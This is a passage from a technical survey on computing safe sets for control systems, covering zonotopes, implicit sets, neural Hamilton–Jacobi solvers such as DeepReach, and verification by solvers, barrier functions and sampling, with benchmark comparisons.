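If the kernel is an n-dimensional ball, the convex hull of N points in it fills at most N/2ⁿ of its volume. To see this, draw a smaller ball on each line from the kernel's centre to one of the points, with that line as the diameter. The smaller balls together cover the hull, and each has at most half the kernel's radius, so at most 1/2ⁿ of its volume. For 120 points in 20 dimensions, the bound is 0.011%. Filling half the kernel would take at least 524,288 points, or three weeks at the rod's rate of 3.5 seconds per direction.

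### Random directions for a 12-variable quadrotor

In *A sampling-based approach to scalable constraint satisfaction in linear sampled-data systems*, Kaynama, Gillula and Tomlin (2014) build an inner polytope by random search. Their program starts from a state known to be safe, picks a random direction, and searches along it for the last state that passes a safety test. When the limits are polytopes, the test is a linear program that searches for a sequence of controls that keeps the state inside a reduced K over the horizon. K is reduced by a margin that covers the motion between measurements and the errors of the discretised model. The convex hull of the states found lies inside the kernel.

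They applied this to a 12-variable quadrotor model, linearised around hovering, with a horizon of 2 seconds. The controller measures the state ten times a second, and the aircraft can travel about half a metre between measurements. Each new vertex took about 3 seconds, so the largest run, with 3,000 vertices, would have taken about two and a half hours.

They also prove that, with many samples, the missing volume shrinks in proportion to N^(−2/(n−1)), where N is the number of vertices, until only the part lost to the margin remains. Halving the error takes twice as many vertices in three dimensions, 45 times as many in 12 and over 700 times as many in 20. According to the theory they use, no method that samples points on the boundary can converge faster. The computation per vertex grows only polynomially with n, but the computation needed for a fixed accuracy grows exponentially.

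### Zonotopes

A better choice of shape can avoid this problem for some kernels. A zonotope is the set of points

centre + λ₁g₁ + … + λₚgₚ, with every λᵢ between −1 and 1,

where the vectors gᵢ are called generators. The 20-dimensional cube needs only 20 generators, so a program can store it exactly with 420 numbers. Linear maps and Minkowski sums of zonotopes are again zonotopes, but intersections generally are not.

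Mitchell, Budzis and Bolyachevets avoid intersections by working forward in time. They fix the directions of the generators and use convex optimisation to choose the zonotope's centre and the length of each generator. The optimisation also assigns a control to each generator, so the control depends on where in the zonotope the state lies. The constraints keep the moving zonotope inside a box-shaped K at every step. In the running example, with generators along the axes, this recovers the finite-horizon kernel exactly, but in general the result depends on the chosen directions. The optimisation also maximises the sum of the generators' lengths rather than the zonotope's volume, which would take too much computation.

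They demonstrated the method on a six-variable nonlinear model of a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. They replaced the dynamics with a linear model and treated the linearisation error as a disturbance, which they enlarged by 10% for caution. With 48 generators and a horizon of 2 seconds, the zonotope was larger than a set that earlier work had computed with ellipsoids. However, the comparison favours the zonotope because they allowed a wider range of roll angles and controls than the earlier work did.

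Constrained zonotopes, which add linear equations on the λᵢ, also allow exact intersections. Vinod, Weiss and Di Cairano (2024), in *Projection-free computation of robust controllable sets with constrained zonotopes*, used them to compute, in under 15 seconds, an inner approximation of a controllable set for a 100-dimensional linear system with disturbances. This set contains the states that can reach a given target in 20 steps while respecting the limits. It is not the same as a viability kernel, but if the target is controlled invariant, every state that can safely reach it belongs to the kernel, and allowing more steps gives larger inner approximations.

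### Implicit sets

A safety filter only needs to check whether the next state is safe, so it does not need a list of vertices or facets. Anevlavis, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled invariant sets*, therefore describe a set of pairs, each a state and a short plan of controls that keeps the state in K for ever. A state is safe if it is paired with at least one plan, which can be found by linear programming.

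The method covers an infinite future with a finite plan by using controls that eventually repeat. It first applies a feedback that removes the effect of the starting state after a fixed number of steps, which is possible for any controllable linear system. From then on, the state depends only on recent controls, so once the controls repeat, the states repeat too, and checking one full cycle is enough.

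The running example needs only a one-step plan, in which the control moves the state from x to some point z and then holds it there. Holding it requires |z| ≤ c. If one step multiplies distances by L, the largest x from which the control can reach such a z is (c + c(L − 1))/L = c, so the plans cover exactly the kernel [−c, c]. For 20 copies of the example, the description takes 160 inequalities in 40 unknowns and doesn't list the cube's million vertices.

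Without disturbances, Anevlavis and colleagues computed implicit sets for 200-dimensional systems in under half a second when K had 400 facets, and for 100-dimensional systems in about 5 seconds when K had 10,000 facets. With disturbances, they report results for systems with up to 20 dimensions.

They also measured accuracy against the exact kernel on random polytopes. Sets based on plans that alternate between two controls filled 100% of the kernel in two dimensions and 98% in six. The share filled by a method that computes a single ellipsoid fell from 46% to 4%. The comparison stops at six dimensions because the exact polytope program did not finish within several hours for seven. For the 200-dimensional sets, the only evidence of accuracy is a theorem that, without disturbances, the sets approach the kernel exponentially fast as the plans get longer, provided the system has an equilibrium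 strictly inside the limits.

Anevlavis and colleagues show why that condition matters with an example in which the only equilibrium lies at a corner of the allowed region. All of K is viable, yet their method finds only a single point. Large disturbances can also make the method miss most of the kernel. In a four-dimensional test, the computed set filled 99.7% of the kernel when disturbances were at most 0.10, but only 10.5% when they could reach 0.30. At 0.35 the computed set was empty, although the true kernel was not.

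An implicit set can serve directly as a safety filter. At each step, the program finds the control closest to the requested one, subject to the next state still having a plan. For a simulated robot exploring an unknown area, the program also had to rebuild the set whenever the map changed. This took an average of 2.87 seconds per step, far too slow for real-time use with the robot's 0.1-second time step. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) builds filters from zonotopes and from another kind of implicit set, the states for which a predictive controller can find a valid plan. It scales these sets by a single factor, so the filter can account for how close the state is to the edge.

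### Nonlinear systems

When the dynamics are nonlinear, choosing the largest safe zonotope is no longer a convex problem. Schäfer, Gruber and Althoff solve a series of convex approximations, each of which updates the zonotope and its controller together (*Scalable Computation of Robust Control Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Systems*). They seek a set in which the system can stay for ever despite disturbances, whereas the quadrotor result covers only a finite horizon. Schäfer and Althoff use polynomial approximations instead of linear ones and report better results, especially in higher dimensions (*Computing Robust Control Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Systems Using Polynomial Controller Synthesis*).

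These methods look for a large safe set, but without the exact kernel it is hard to tell how much they miss. *Computing Controlled Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems* (Brown, Khajenejad and colleagues, 2023) tackles the harder problem of approximating the largest controlled invariant set to within a guaranteed precision. Its method repeatedly refines the approximation and applies to discrete-time systems in which the control enters linearly.

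A single zonotope or ellipsoid is also limited by being convex, which no optimisation can change. In the two-aircraft problem, the safe states surround the unsafe ones. A convex safe set must lie entirely on one side of the unsafe set, so it cannot include both the states where the other aircraft is safely to the left and those where it is safely to the right. Covering both takes several shapes, and the number needed can grow quickly when the unsafe set is complicated.

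## From three vehicles to a 40-dimensional network: neural solvers

A neural network can represent the value function V without a grid, and the safe set it describes need not be convex. The network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes a state and a time and returns an estimate of V. Each additional state variable adds one input, which requires only 512 more weights in DeepReach, a method Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2020. Good weights are hard to find because a high-dimensional system usually has no table of correct values to fit.

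### Training on the equation

DeepReach avoids the need for correct values by training on the Hamilton–Jacobi inequality itself. If V is the network's current function, its residual at state x and time t is

r(x, t) = min{ ∂V/∂t + H, l − V }.

The residual at a point is how far V is from satisfying the inequality there. It is zero for the true value function wherever the slopes exist. A computer can calculate a network's slopes exactly, so it can evaluate the residual anywhere without knowing the true V. At each training step, the program draws 65,000 random states, averages the size of the residual over them, and adjusts the weights to reduce this average.

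The loss, which training reduces, also includes the difference between V and l at the final time T. Without this term, training could produce a useless function. In the running example, the function V = 0 has no slope, and l − V = 1 − |x| is never negative inside K, so its residual is zero throughout K even though it marks every state as unsafe.

Training moves backward from the final time, T. For Air3D, the two-aircraft test problem, the first 10,000 steps fit only the condition V = l at T. Over the next 100,000 steps, the program samples times from an interval that gradually extends from T back to the start. The value at an early time depends on the values at later times, so the network should get the later values roughly right first.

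The residual contains the slopes of V, so the network has to get these right as well as the values. The most common type of network, ReLU, produces a function made of linear pieces, so its slope jumps where they meet. DeepReach uses sine functions between its layers instead, which makes the slopes smooth. When Bansal and Tomlin tried ReLU and two other standard functions on Air3D, the mean squared error was about ten times as large with each as with sine.

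### Three aircraft and a narrow road

Training on Air3D took 16 hours on one graphics processor. The mean squared error was 0.00019, a typical error of 0.014 when the collision distance is 0.25. The network misclassified 0.43% of the volume. Molu's grid program solved Air3D in 31 seconds, so a network has no advantage with three state variables.

Bansal and Tomlin then posed the same problem without relative coordinates, using all six variables of the two vehicles. The three-dimensional solution still gives the correct answer for comparison. Training took 17 hours, and the mean squared error was 0.00021, almost the same as before.

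The nine-dimensional problem has three vehicles, a pursuer and two evaders, and a collision occurs when any two come too close. The usual shortcut is to solve each pair separately and combine the unsafe sets, but this misses states in which an evader can escape the pursuer only by running into the other evader. After 20 hours of training, the network's unsafe set included such states. In a simulation starting from one of these states, the pursuer forced the evaders to collide with each other. When the simulation started just outside the unsafe set, the evaders narrowly escaped.

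In the ten-dimensional problem, a car has to pass a stranded vehicle by moving into the lane of an oncoming car. Each moving car has five state variables, and both must reach their goals without colliding or leaving the road. Training took 25 hours. With the learned controller as a safety filter, the oncoming car swerved towards the kerb and the first car took a tighter path around the stranded vehicle.

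Bansal and Tomlin give no error figures for the nine- and ten-dimensional problems, only example trajectories. The trajectories are weak evidence because the simulated vehicles use controls taken from the network being tested. A collision may be due to poor learned controls for the evaders, and an escape may be due to poor learned controls for the pursuer.

### What a small loss guarantees

Hofgard (2024) proves in *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* that, under certain conditions, if the loss goes to zero over a sequence of networks, the largest error in V does too. This loss is the largest residual anywhere in the region plus the largest error at the final time. The result holds for any training procedure, but it gives no rate of convergence, so it cannot be used to turn a particular loss into a bound on the error.

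Actual training doesn't meet the theorem's condition, because a program can evaluate the residual only at sample points, which become sparse in high dimension. The main phase of DeepReach's training uses a total of 6.5 billion random points. In ten dimensions, a grid with that many points would have fewer than ten per axis.

DeepReach also reduces the average residual rather than the largest, and a function with a tiny average residual can still be wrong. One example is the zigzag that satisfies 1 − |l'| = 0 except at its corners. If we round the corners slightly, the residual is zero except in a few narrow strips, so its average can be as small as we like even though the function is still a zigzag and not the distance to the edge.

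For some systems, no smooth network can make the largest residual small. Suppose a vehicle approaches a square post at speed 1 and can move sideways at up to speed 1. Let d be the distance ahead to the post's centre and y the sideways offset, so that d' = −1 and y' = u. With w as half the post's width, the safety margin is l = max(|d|, |y|) − w. If |y| is less than d, the best control is to steer away from the centre line, and over a long enough horizon

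V = (d + |y|)/2 − w.

V has a valley along y = 0, where dodging left and dodging right are equally good. On either side of it, the slopes are ½ in d and ±½ in y, so H = −½ + ½ = 0 and the inequality holds. A smooth network that approximates V must have a point in the valley where its slope in y is zero. H and the residual are both about −½ at that point, however narrow the valley floor is. Better training can shrink the region where this happens and lower the average residual in magnitude, but the largest stays near ½.

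Hofgard rules such cases out by assuming that V has continuous slopes everywhere, and leaves functions with kinks to future work. This restriction is severe because the value functions of the running example and of most collision problems have kinks. Even the margin l in Air3D has a kink where the distance between the aircraft is zero, although Hofgard considers Air3D covered.

Training on the largest residual can still help. A DeepReach network trained on Air3D for 100,000 steps was least accurate when the aircraft faced each other, where escaping left and escaping right are mirror images. Hofgard trained it for another 1,000 steps on the largest residual in each sample. This took about five minutes and noticeably reduced the largest error.

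### Labels from simulated trajectories

Later versions of DeepReach build the final condition into the network's formula. They write

V(x, t) = l(x) + (T − t)·O(x, t),

where O is the output of the network. At t = T the second term vanishes and V equals l exactly, so the loss needs only the residual. This removes one source of error, but training can still go badly wrong.

*Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (Feng, Qiu and Bansal, 2025) gives another example of a network that reaches a low average residual but learns the wrong function. The example is a drone that moves vertically between a floor and a ceiling. Its state has only three variables: height, vertical speed and a constant that sets the strength of its thrust. Even with the exact final condition, DeepReach learned a function that marks far too many states as safe, with a mean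 squared error of 7.81.

To fix this, they give the network approximate values of V, called labels, at some states. Since V is defined for the best control, the smallest margin on any simulated trajectory is a lower bound on V, apart from errors due to the time step. The program searches for good trajectories by model predictive control, which simulates many candidate control sequences and picks the best. It tries 100 random variations of a sequence, keeps the best one, and repeats this ten times. Every state along the best trajectory also gets a label, so 300 starting states for the drone gave about 10,000 labels in one second.

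Searching over long horizons gives poor trajectories, so the program searches only 0.2 seconds ahead and uses the network's own value at the end of that time. It generates new labels as training moves backward. In a final stage, it multiplies the penalty by 100 wherever the network gives a positive value to a state with a negative label, to reduce the number of false-safe states.

For the drone, the labels reduced the mean squared error to 0.009. Feng and colleagues also shrank the computed safe set until it passed a statistical test for 99.9% safety. The resulting set filled 24.62% of the state space, compared with 26.22% for the true safe set. Training on 10 million labels without the residual gave a mean squared error of 0.41 and no set that passed the test. So the labels guide training towards the right function, and the residual makes that function consistent between the labelled points.

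The 13-dimensional quadrotor has three variables for position, four for orientation, three for velocity and three for rotation rates. It must avoid an endless vertical cylinder for one second. With the exact final condition alone, the tested safe set filled 71.26% of the state space after 1.6 hours of training. Adding labels raised this to 93.69% and the training time to 3 hours. The true safe set must fill somewhat less than 96.91%, because 3.09% of states already touch the obstacle and some others lead to unavoidable collisions. When Feng and colleagues trained the network without gradually moving backward in time, the tested safe set was empty.

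Their method does not handle disturbances or opponents. In a two-player game, the simulations would also have to search for the opponent's best moves, because a state labeled safe against a weak opponent may be unsafe against a stronger one. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) describes MPC-guided Adversarial DeepReach (MADR), a 2025 method, as the extension of this approach to two-player games.

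### Time slices without a discount

Another way to avoid false solutions is to replace the residual with an update rule that has only one solution. Methods based on reinforcement learning usually do this with a discount factor, the multiplier below 1 that Tabbara and colleagues also used. Repeated updates then converge to that solution, but it isn't the original V.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, get a unique solution without a discount. They divide the horizon into slices a time Δ apart and solve them one at a time, starting from V = l at the final time. Let V⁺ be the slice just solved and V the unknown slice before it. They replace the time derivative with (V⁺(x) − V(x))/Δ. They also replace the Hamiltonian with (M(x) − V(x))/δ, where δ is a short step and M(x) is the largest value of V(x + δf(x, u)) over all controls u. Setting the sum of the two to zero and solving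 for V(x) gives

V(x) = (1 − β)V⁺(x) + βM(x), with β = Δ/(Δ + δ).

Since V can never exceed l, the full rule is

V(x) = min{ l(x), (1 − β)V⁺(x) + βM(x) }.

V appears on both sides of the equation because M(x) depends on V at nearby states. So the program starts from a guess for V, calculates the right-hand side, uses the result as the next guess, and repeats.

This converges to the same function from any initial guess. If two guesses differ by at most D at any state, their values of M also differ by at most D, and the rule multiplies that difference by β. The V⁺ term is the same for both guesses, and taking the minimum with l cannot widen the gap, so after one pass the guesses differ by at most βD. Since β is less than 1, repeated passes shrink the gap toward zero. Lee and colleagues use Δ = 0.02 seconds and δ = 0.005, which gives β = 0.8, so 21 passes reduce any initial gap to less than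 1% of its size.

In the running example, we can solve this rule exactly. Outside [−c, c], the slope of V grows by a factor of 1/(1 − Δ) per slice instead of the correct e^Δ. For c = 0.5, a horizon of 3 and Δ = 0.02, the computed edge is 0.5241 instead of 0.5249, an error on the safe side here. Lee and colleagues prove that, for general systems, the exact slices converge to the viscosity solution as both Δ and δ go to zero.

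That proof doesn't cover the networks that approximate the slices. Each slice has its own network, which starts from the previous network's weights and trains for 30,000 steps. The program simulates trajectories, calculates target values from the update rule, and fits the network to those values. It uses the slopes of V only to choose the controls in the simulations, so errors in the slopes don't enter the loss directly.

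For the quadrotor and a 40-dimensional network, Lee and colleagues calculate a second target by following a simulated trajectory through up to 20 slices already solved. They use the smaller of the two targets, so a state is labeled safe only if it is safe under both. About 42% of the starting states come from the current boundary. The program finds these by taking a state on each side of the boundary and repeatedly halving the line between them.

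### Volume scores and boundary errors

Lee and colleagues compared the methods on the drone, the quadrotor and the 40-dimensional network. The overlap score in the table compares the set of states that the neural network marks as safe with the set from which its controller succeeds in simulation. It is the volume the two sets share divided by the volume they cover together. The false-safe rate is the share of the marked states from which the controller fails. For each method, the table gives the run with the best overlap across several learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the weights.

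| Method | Drone: overlap | Drone: false-safe | Quadrotor: overlap | Quadrotor: false-safe | 40 dimensions: overlap | 40 dimensions: false-safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReach | 0.186 | 81.4% | 0.929 | 3.7% | 0.927 | 6.6% |
| DeepReach with simulated labels | 0.974 | 1.4% | 0.998 | 0.14% | 0.983 | 0.25% |
| Contract2Reach | 0.996 | 0.06% | 0.993 | 0.24% | 0.963 | 3.0% |

Contract2Reach was best on the drone, and DeepReach with simulated labels was slightly better on the other two. But the overlap score measures whether a network agrees with its own controller. If the controller fails from states that a better one could keep safe, and the network marks those states unsafe, the score stays high. For the quadrotor, nobody has a reference solution that would reveal this error.

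Reference solutions exist for the drone and the 40-dimensional system, so Lee and colleagues also compared the boundaries on 100 two-dimensional slices through the state space. This comparison reversed the ranking in 40 dimensions. With simulated labels, DeepReach produced the wrong number of boundary curves on 72% of the slices and no boundary on 9%. Contract2Reach produced the wrong number on 27% and always produced a boundary. Its boundary error, averaged over the ten worst slices, was 0.35, compared with 0.42 for DeepReach. Both errors are large, since each variable ranges only from −1 to 1.

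The learning rate also mattered less for Contract2Reach. For the drone with very weak thrust, only a thin region of states is safe. Contract2Reach found this region at all five learning rates, while DeepReach with simulated labels missed it at four of them.

### Forty dimensions and one publisher

The 40-dimensional system is a mathematical model of a network in which one node, the publisher, influences 39 others, the subscribers. The task is to bring the state into a target set within one second, so the computed set is a reachable set rather than a viability kernel, and a false-safe state is one that misses the target. The dynamics are

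x₀' = −0.5x₀,

xᵢ' = −x₀ − 0.5xᵢ + 0.4uᵢ − 20x₀²xᵢ, for i = 1 to 39,

with each uᵢ between −0.5 and 0.5. The target contains the states where x₀² plus the average of the 39 values xᵢ² is less than 0.25².

The 40 dimensions are nearly independent. No control affects the publisher, so its path x₀(s) = x₀(0)e^(−0.5s) is known in advance. Given that path, each subscriber is a separate linear system with its own control. The subscribers share only the publisher's influence, the arrival time, and the average used to define the target.

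Lee and colleagues use this structure to calculate the reference answer. At a given time s, the control can bring subscriber i anywhere within a distance D(s) of the point mᵢ(s) it would reach without control. Its smallest possible distance from zero is |mᵢ(s)| − D(s), or zero if that is negative. Squaring these distances, averaging them and adding x₀(s)² gives the best possible result at time s. The program then finds the best arrival time by searching over s alone, although the problem has 40 state variables.

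The structure also makes a high volume score easy to achieve. The publisher can come within 0.25 of zero in time only if |x₀| starts below 0.412. In random draws of 39 subscribers, the average of their squares varies little, so the outcome depends almost entirely on x₀. By a rough calculation from the reference formula, nearly all random states with |x₀| below 0.40 can reach the target and almost none of the others can. A rule that checked only the publisher would have an overlap of about 0.98 with the true set, close to the best score in the table. The two-dimensional slices are a harder test because they set many subscribers to the same value, which almost never happens in a random draw.

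Feng and colleagues had used a different 40-dimensional publisher–subscriber system. Their method recovered 97.14% of the true reachable set, while DeepReach with only the exact final condition recovered 38.21%. The reference answer again came from splitting the system into parts.

### Training only on the boundary

For robot arms, one can compute points on the kernel's boundary directly and train a network on them. In *VBOC*, La Rocca, Saveriano and Del Prete (2023) fix the joints' angles and direction of motion, then look for the highest speed from which the arm can still come to rest without exceeding its limits on angle, speed and torque. The solution to this optimal control problem is a state on the boundary of the viability kernel.

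This works because slower motion in the same direction is also safe. If the arm follows the same path at a fraction α of the speed, the torque needed for the motion is multiplied by α², while the torque that holds the arm up against gravity stays the same. The total therefore lies between the original torque and the holding torque, so it is within the limits if both of those are. The highest safe speed for each position and direction then fully describes the kernel. The braking car's kernel has the same form, with v ≤ 4√d.

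The network learns this highest speed instead of a value function over the whole state space. It needs no unsafe examples, and all its training points are on the boundary. La Rocca and colleagues argue that even a local optimum of the control problem is on the boundary, but their proof assumes that a slightly faster start could follow a similar path. If the faster start needs a very different path, the solver can stop too early, but the label is then too low, which is a safe error.

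They tested the method on pendulums with one, two and three links, whose joints can turn at up to 10 radians per second. The table gives the root-mean-square error, in radians per second, of the estimated highest safe speed. Active learning, the comparison method, repeatedly tests states near the boundary of a trained classifier.

| State variables | VBOC | Active learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.048 |
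| 4 | 0.078 | 0.269 |
| 6 | 0.175 | 0.369 |

In six dimensions, VBOC took less than 30 minutes to reach the accuracy that active learning reached in 6 hours. But its error more than doubled between four and six dimensions, even though its error on the training points rose only from 0.064 to 0.086. The boundary points were becoming too sparse for the network to interpolate well between them. La Rocca and colleagues acknowledge that the computation VBOC needs still grows exponentially with the dimension.

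### Hamiltonians without a formula

In most DeepReach tests, the control enters the dynamics linearly, so the best control is always at one of its limits and H has a simple formula. But if a vehicle loses speed when it turns, for instance, the best turning rate may be between those limits. The program then has to solve a small optimisation problem at every sample point. Training also requires the derivative of H with respect to the network's weights, which seems to involve working out how the best control would change with the weights.

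In *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation*, Li, Verma and colleagues (2026) prove that this last step is unnecessary. For example, if H(p) = max over u of (pu − u²), where p is a slope of V, the best control is u = p/2, so H = p²/4, with derivative p/2. Differentiating pu − u² with respect to p while holding u fixed gives u, which is also p/2. The derivatives match because a small change in u has no first-order effect on pu − u² at the best control, so the program can treat u as a constant when differentiating H. Li and colleagues prove the same for games with an opponent, provided that the best pair of moves is unique and the order in which the players choose does not matter.

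A test of the method used a pursuit game in which the evader and pursuer each spend energy to move. The two state variables are the distance between the players and the evader's energy advantage. The network misclassified 0.11% of the volume, measured against a grid solution.

### Does cost follow complexity rather than dimension?

Bansal and Tomlin argue that the computing resources DeepReach needs depend on how complex the value function is and not directly on the number of state variables. Their main evidence is Air3D, where the error stayed almost the same when the number of variables rose from three to six. Feng and colleagues make a similar argument from a model racing car with seven variables, which needed 5 hours of training and ten times as many starting states for its labels as the 13-dimensional quadrotor. Their 40-dimensional system took 2.8 hours, about as long as the quadrotor.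 Paudel and Borquez rely on the claim when they add a robot's uncertainty about its own state to the model, because that uncertainty adds n(n + 1)/2 variables when n variables are estimated.

Training times alone are weak evidence for this claim. A DeepReach step took about half a second with either three or ten variables, so the total time mostly reflects how many steps the user chose. The claim depends on how accurate the network is after those steps, but there are no error figures for the nine- and ten-dimensional problems.

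Li and colleagues provide a better test by combining independent copies of their pursuit game, much like the n-dimensional running example. They used 5 pairs (10 variables) and 25 pairs (50 variables), and the evaders fail if any one is caught or loses its energy advantage. Among states that the network marked as safe, simulations ended in failure for 0.9% in 10 dimensions and 3.6% in 50. Among those marked as unsafe, the evaders survived in 5.3% and 14.6%. The false-safe rate rose fourfold with five times as many pairs, so the error per pair stayed about the same, which is far better than exponential growth. But a user who noticed that the pairs were independent could have solved each one on a two-dimensional grid.

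Most of the other large benchmarks also have fewer essential variables than their names suggest. The quadrotor's height and vertical speed have no effect on whether it hits an endless vertical cylinder. Its four orientation variables always form a vector of length 1, so three would be enough. Rotating the whole scene around the cylinder also has no effect on whether they collide.

| Benchmark | State variables | Variables needed |
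|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles | 6 | 3 |
| Three vehicles | 9 | 6 |
| Quadrotor and cylinder | 13 | 9 |
| Publisher and subscribers | 40 | 1, for the search over arrival times |
| 25 pursuit pairs | 50 | 2 for each pair |
| Narrow passage | 10 | 10 |
| Model racing car | 7 | 7 |

DeepReach's results show that a network can do well on such problems without being given these simplifications, which is useful when the structure is hard to spot. Bansal and Tomlin don't expect DeepReach to overcome the curse of dimensionality in general, and suggest that the value functions of many robotic systems may have a hidden low-dimensional structure. Two benchmarks in the table, the narrow passage and the racing car, have no obvious reduction. The narrow passage has no error figures. On the racing car, DeepReach produced no tested safe set without labels, or with labels and 150,000 starting states. With labels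 and 300,000 starting states, the tested set filled 76% of the state space.

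## Checking a learned safe set: proof in two dimensions, sampling in thirteen

A network can reach a low average residual and still mark unsafe states as safe, as DeepReach did for the vertical drone. To check a learned set, researchers either prove a bound on the residual at every state or test random states, which gives a guarantee about only most states. Proofs so far cover systems with only a few state variables. Sampling works in any dimension, but its guarantees still allow serious errors.

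### From a residual bound to two sets

Let V_θ be the network's function. Suppose that at every state and time it satisfies the equation ∂V/∂t + min{0, H} = 0 to within ε₂, and that at the final time T it differs from the margin l by at most ε₁. Solanki and colleagues prove that V_θ then differs from the true V by at most

ε₁ + ε₂(T − t).

Following a trajectory shows why V_θ cannot be much too high. Suppose the system starts at state x at time t and always uses the control that attains H. Along this path, V_θ changes at the rate ∂V_θ/∂t + H, which is at least −ε₂. If we then hold the state fixed at any point on the path and advance time to T, V_θ again falls by at most ε₂ per unit of time, and at T it is within ε₁ of l. So the margin at every point of the path is at least V_θ(x, t) − ε₁ − ε₂(T − t). A similar argument shows that V_θ cannot be much too low.

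The states where V_θ is greater than ε₁ + ε₂(T − t) therefore form an inner approximation of the finite-horizon kernel, and those where V_θ is greater than −(ε₁ + ε₂(T − t)) form an outer approximation.

In the running example with c = 0.5 and a horizon of 1, the kernel's edge is at 0.684. If a network had learned V perfectly but the proven bound were 0.243, the inner set would end at 0.594 and the outer set at 0.773. With ten independent copies, the inner set would contain only a quarter of the kernel's volume.

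### Proving the bound with a solver

CARe, the method of Solanki and colleagues, obtains the bound using dReal, a solver for formulas in nonlinear arithmetic. CARe writes the network and its slopes as one formula, and dReal searches for a state and time where the residual exceeds ε₂. If no such point exists, the bound holds everywhere. If dReal finds one, CARe trains the network further, drawing 10% of the samples near that point, and checks again. Training penalises the largest residual in each batch as well as the average.

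In the case study, the network, which had one hidden layer of 16 neurons, learned which positions and velocities a double integrator can reach within one time unit from a disc of starting states. The table shows the successive attempts, with the total bound at the end of the horizon.

| Total bound | Solver time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1,367 s | proved |
| 0.27 | 22 s | counterexample |
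| 0.27, after 181 s of retraining | 2,735 s | proved |
| 0.243 | 5,537 s | proved |
| 0.219 | 237 s | counterexample |

Further training could not reach 0.219, so 0.243 was the best proven bound. A shift of 0.243 is large for this problem, because the function that describes the starting disc never falls below −0.5.

The solver limits how large the network can be. Each added neuron or layer lengthens the formula, and DeepReach typically uses three layers of 512 neurons. Each added state variable also enlarges the region dReal has to search. No algorithm can decide every formula of this kind exactly, so dReal allows a small tolerance. As a result, it may report a spurious counterexample, but if it reports that none exists, that is proven.

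For the vehicle approaching a square post, the proven ε₂ cannot fall below about ½, even with a perfect solver, because every smooth approximation of V has a residual at least that large somewhere.

### Barrier functions

A control barrier function B is easier to verify than a value function because it only has to satisfy inequalities. The set where B ≥ 0 must lie inside K, and at each of its states some control must satisfy

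∇B·f(x, u) + αB ≥ 0,

where α is a positive constant. At the edge, where B = 0, this control prevents B from falling, so the set is controlled invariant for all time. In the running example, B = a² − x² meets the condition with α = 1 for every a up to c. For a larger a it fails at the edge.

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that verifies neural barrier functions without a general solver. The program divides the state space into simplices, the higher-dimensional counterparts of triangles. On each simplex, it works through the network layer by layer to find linear functions that lie above and below B and its slopes. It then combines these with linear bounds on the dynamics, so the inequality is simple to check. If the bounds are too loose to show whether the inequality holds,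 the program splits the simplex along its longest edge and repeats the process.

On identical networks, the new method took 1.7 seconds where dReal took 635, and 5.8 seconds where dReal took 1,820. dReal ran out of time in two other cases, including a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons that the new method verified in 145 seconds. The benchmarks range from two-variable systems to a four-variable system, a cart balancing a pole. The hardest case took 36 minutes and over three million regions, although its network had only two layers of 64 neurons.

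These results remove much of the limit on network size, but the number of simplices still grows exponentially with dimension. Before any splitting, the standard division of an n-dimensional cube produces n! simplices, which is 24 in four dimensions and 6.2 billion in 13.

In *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) give an exact test for ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear. The test applies to systems without a free control, such as a robot with a fixed controller. They prove that the set is invariant exactly when the velocity never points outward on any linear piece of its boundary, so a failed test shows that the set is not invariant. An earlier exact method also had to examine every combination of pieces that meet. For a 20-dimensional cube, that would mean checking about 3.5 billion corners, edges and other faces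 instead of 40 flat sides. However, a network's boundary can still have a huge number of pieces, since the number of linear regions can double with each neuron.

### Testing the safe set by simulation

Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, test a learned set S as a pollster would. They draw N random states from S, simulate each one under the network's own controller, and count the k trajectories that fail. If a share p of S really failed, the probability of seeing k failures or fewer would be the sum below. They choose p so that

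Σ C(N, i) pⁱ(1 − p)^(N−i) ≤ β, summed from i = 0 to k.

With confidence 1 − β, at most a share p of S is then unsafe.

The formula does not contain the state dimension, so a bound of p = 0.0001 at β = 10⁻¹⁶ requires about 368,000 simulations with no failures, whether the system has 3 variables or 13. Reducing p tenfold requires ten times as many.

Lin and Bansal derive the bound in two ways. Scenario optimisation replaces a requirement on almost all states with the same requirement on a random sample, and lets the user discard k of the sampled constraints. Conformal prediction ranks the simulated margins and gives a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution for the safe share of S. They also prove that the standard "split" form of conformal prediction is in general a case of scenario optimisation.

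Allowing some failures can make the usable set much larger. For the nine-variable problem with three vehicles, an earlier test that allowed none certified 56% of the state space as at least 99.999% safe, while the new test certified 81% as at least 99.974% safe. In a six-variable rocket landing with no-go zones, no level of the learned function passed at 99.99%. After Lin and Bansal retrained the network on simulated outcomes, a set filling 19% of the space passed. These tests had no opponent, and Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work.

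### ConDR: training towards the safe side

DeepReach penalises positive and negative residuals equally, so V_θ is as likely to be too high as too low. In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) penalise mainly the errors that create false-safe states. Let s = T − t be the time remaining, and

r = ∂V_θ/∂s − H.

If r ≤ 0 and V_θ ≤ l everywhere, and V_θ = l at the final time, then the learned value V_θ never exceeds the true value V. Along the path of the best control, V_θ changes at the rate −r, so it never falls. Since the margin l is at least V_θ at every point, it stays at or above the starting value of V_θ along the whole path. The set where V_θ > 0 therefore lies inside the true safe set.

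The network's formula guarantees the second condition and the final one. It subtracts s times a positive quantity from l, so V_θ cannot be above l whatever the weights are. Training aims for r ≤ −ε, where the margin ε leaves room for small errors. The loss is a weighted sum of three averages:

- max(0, r + ε), the one-sided penalty, with weight 1
- min(|r + ε|, l − V_θ), with weight 1.2
- max(0, −(r + ε)), with weight 0.15.

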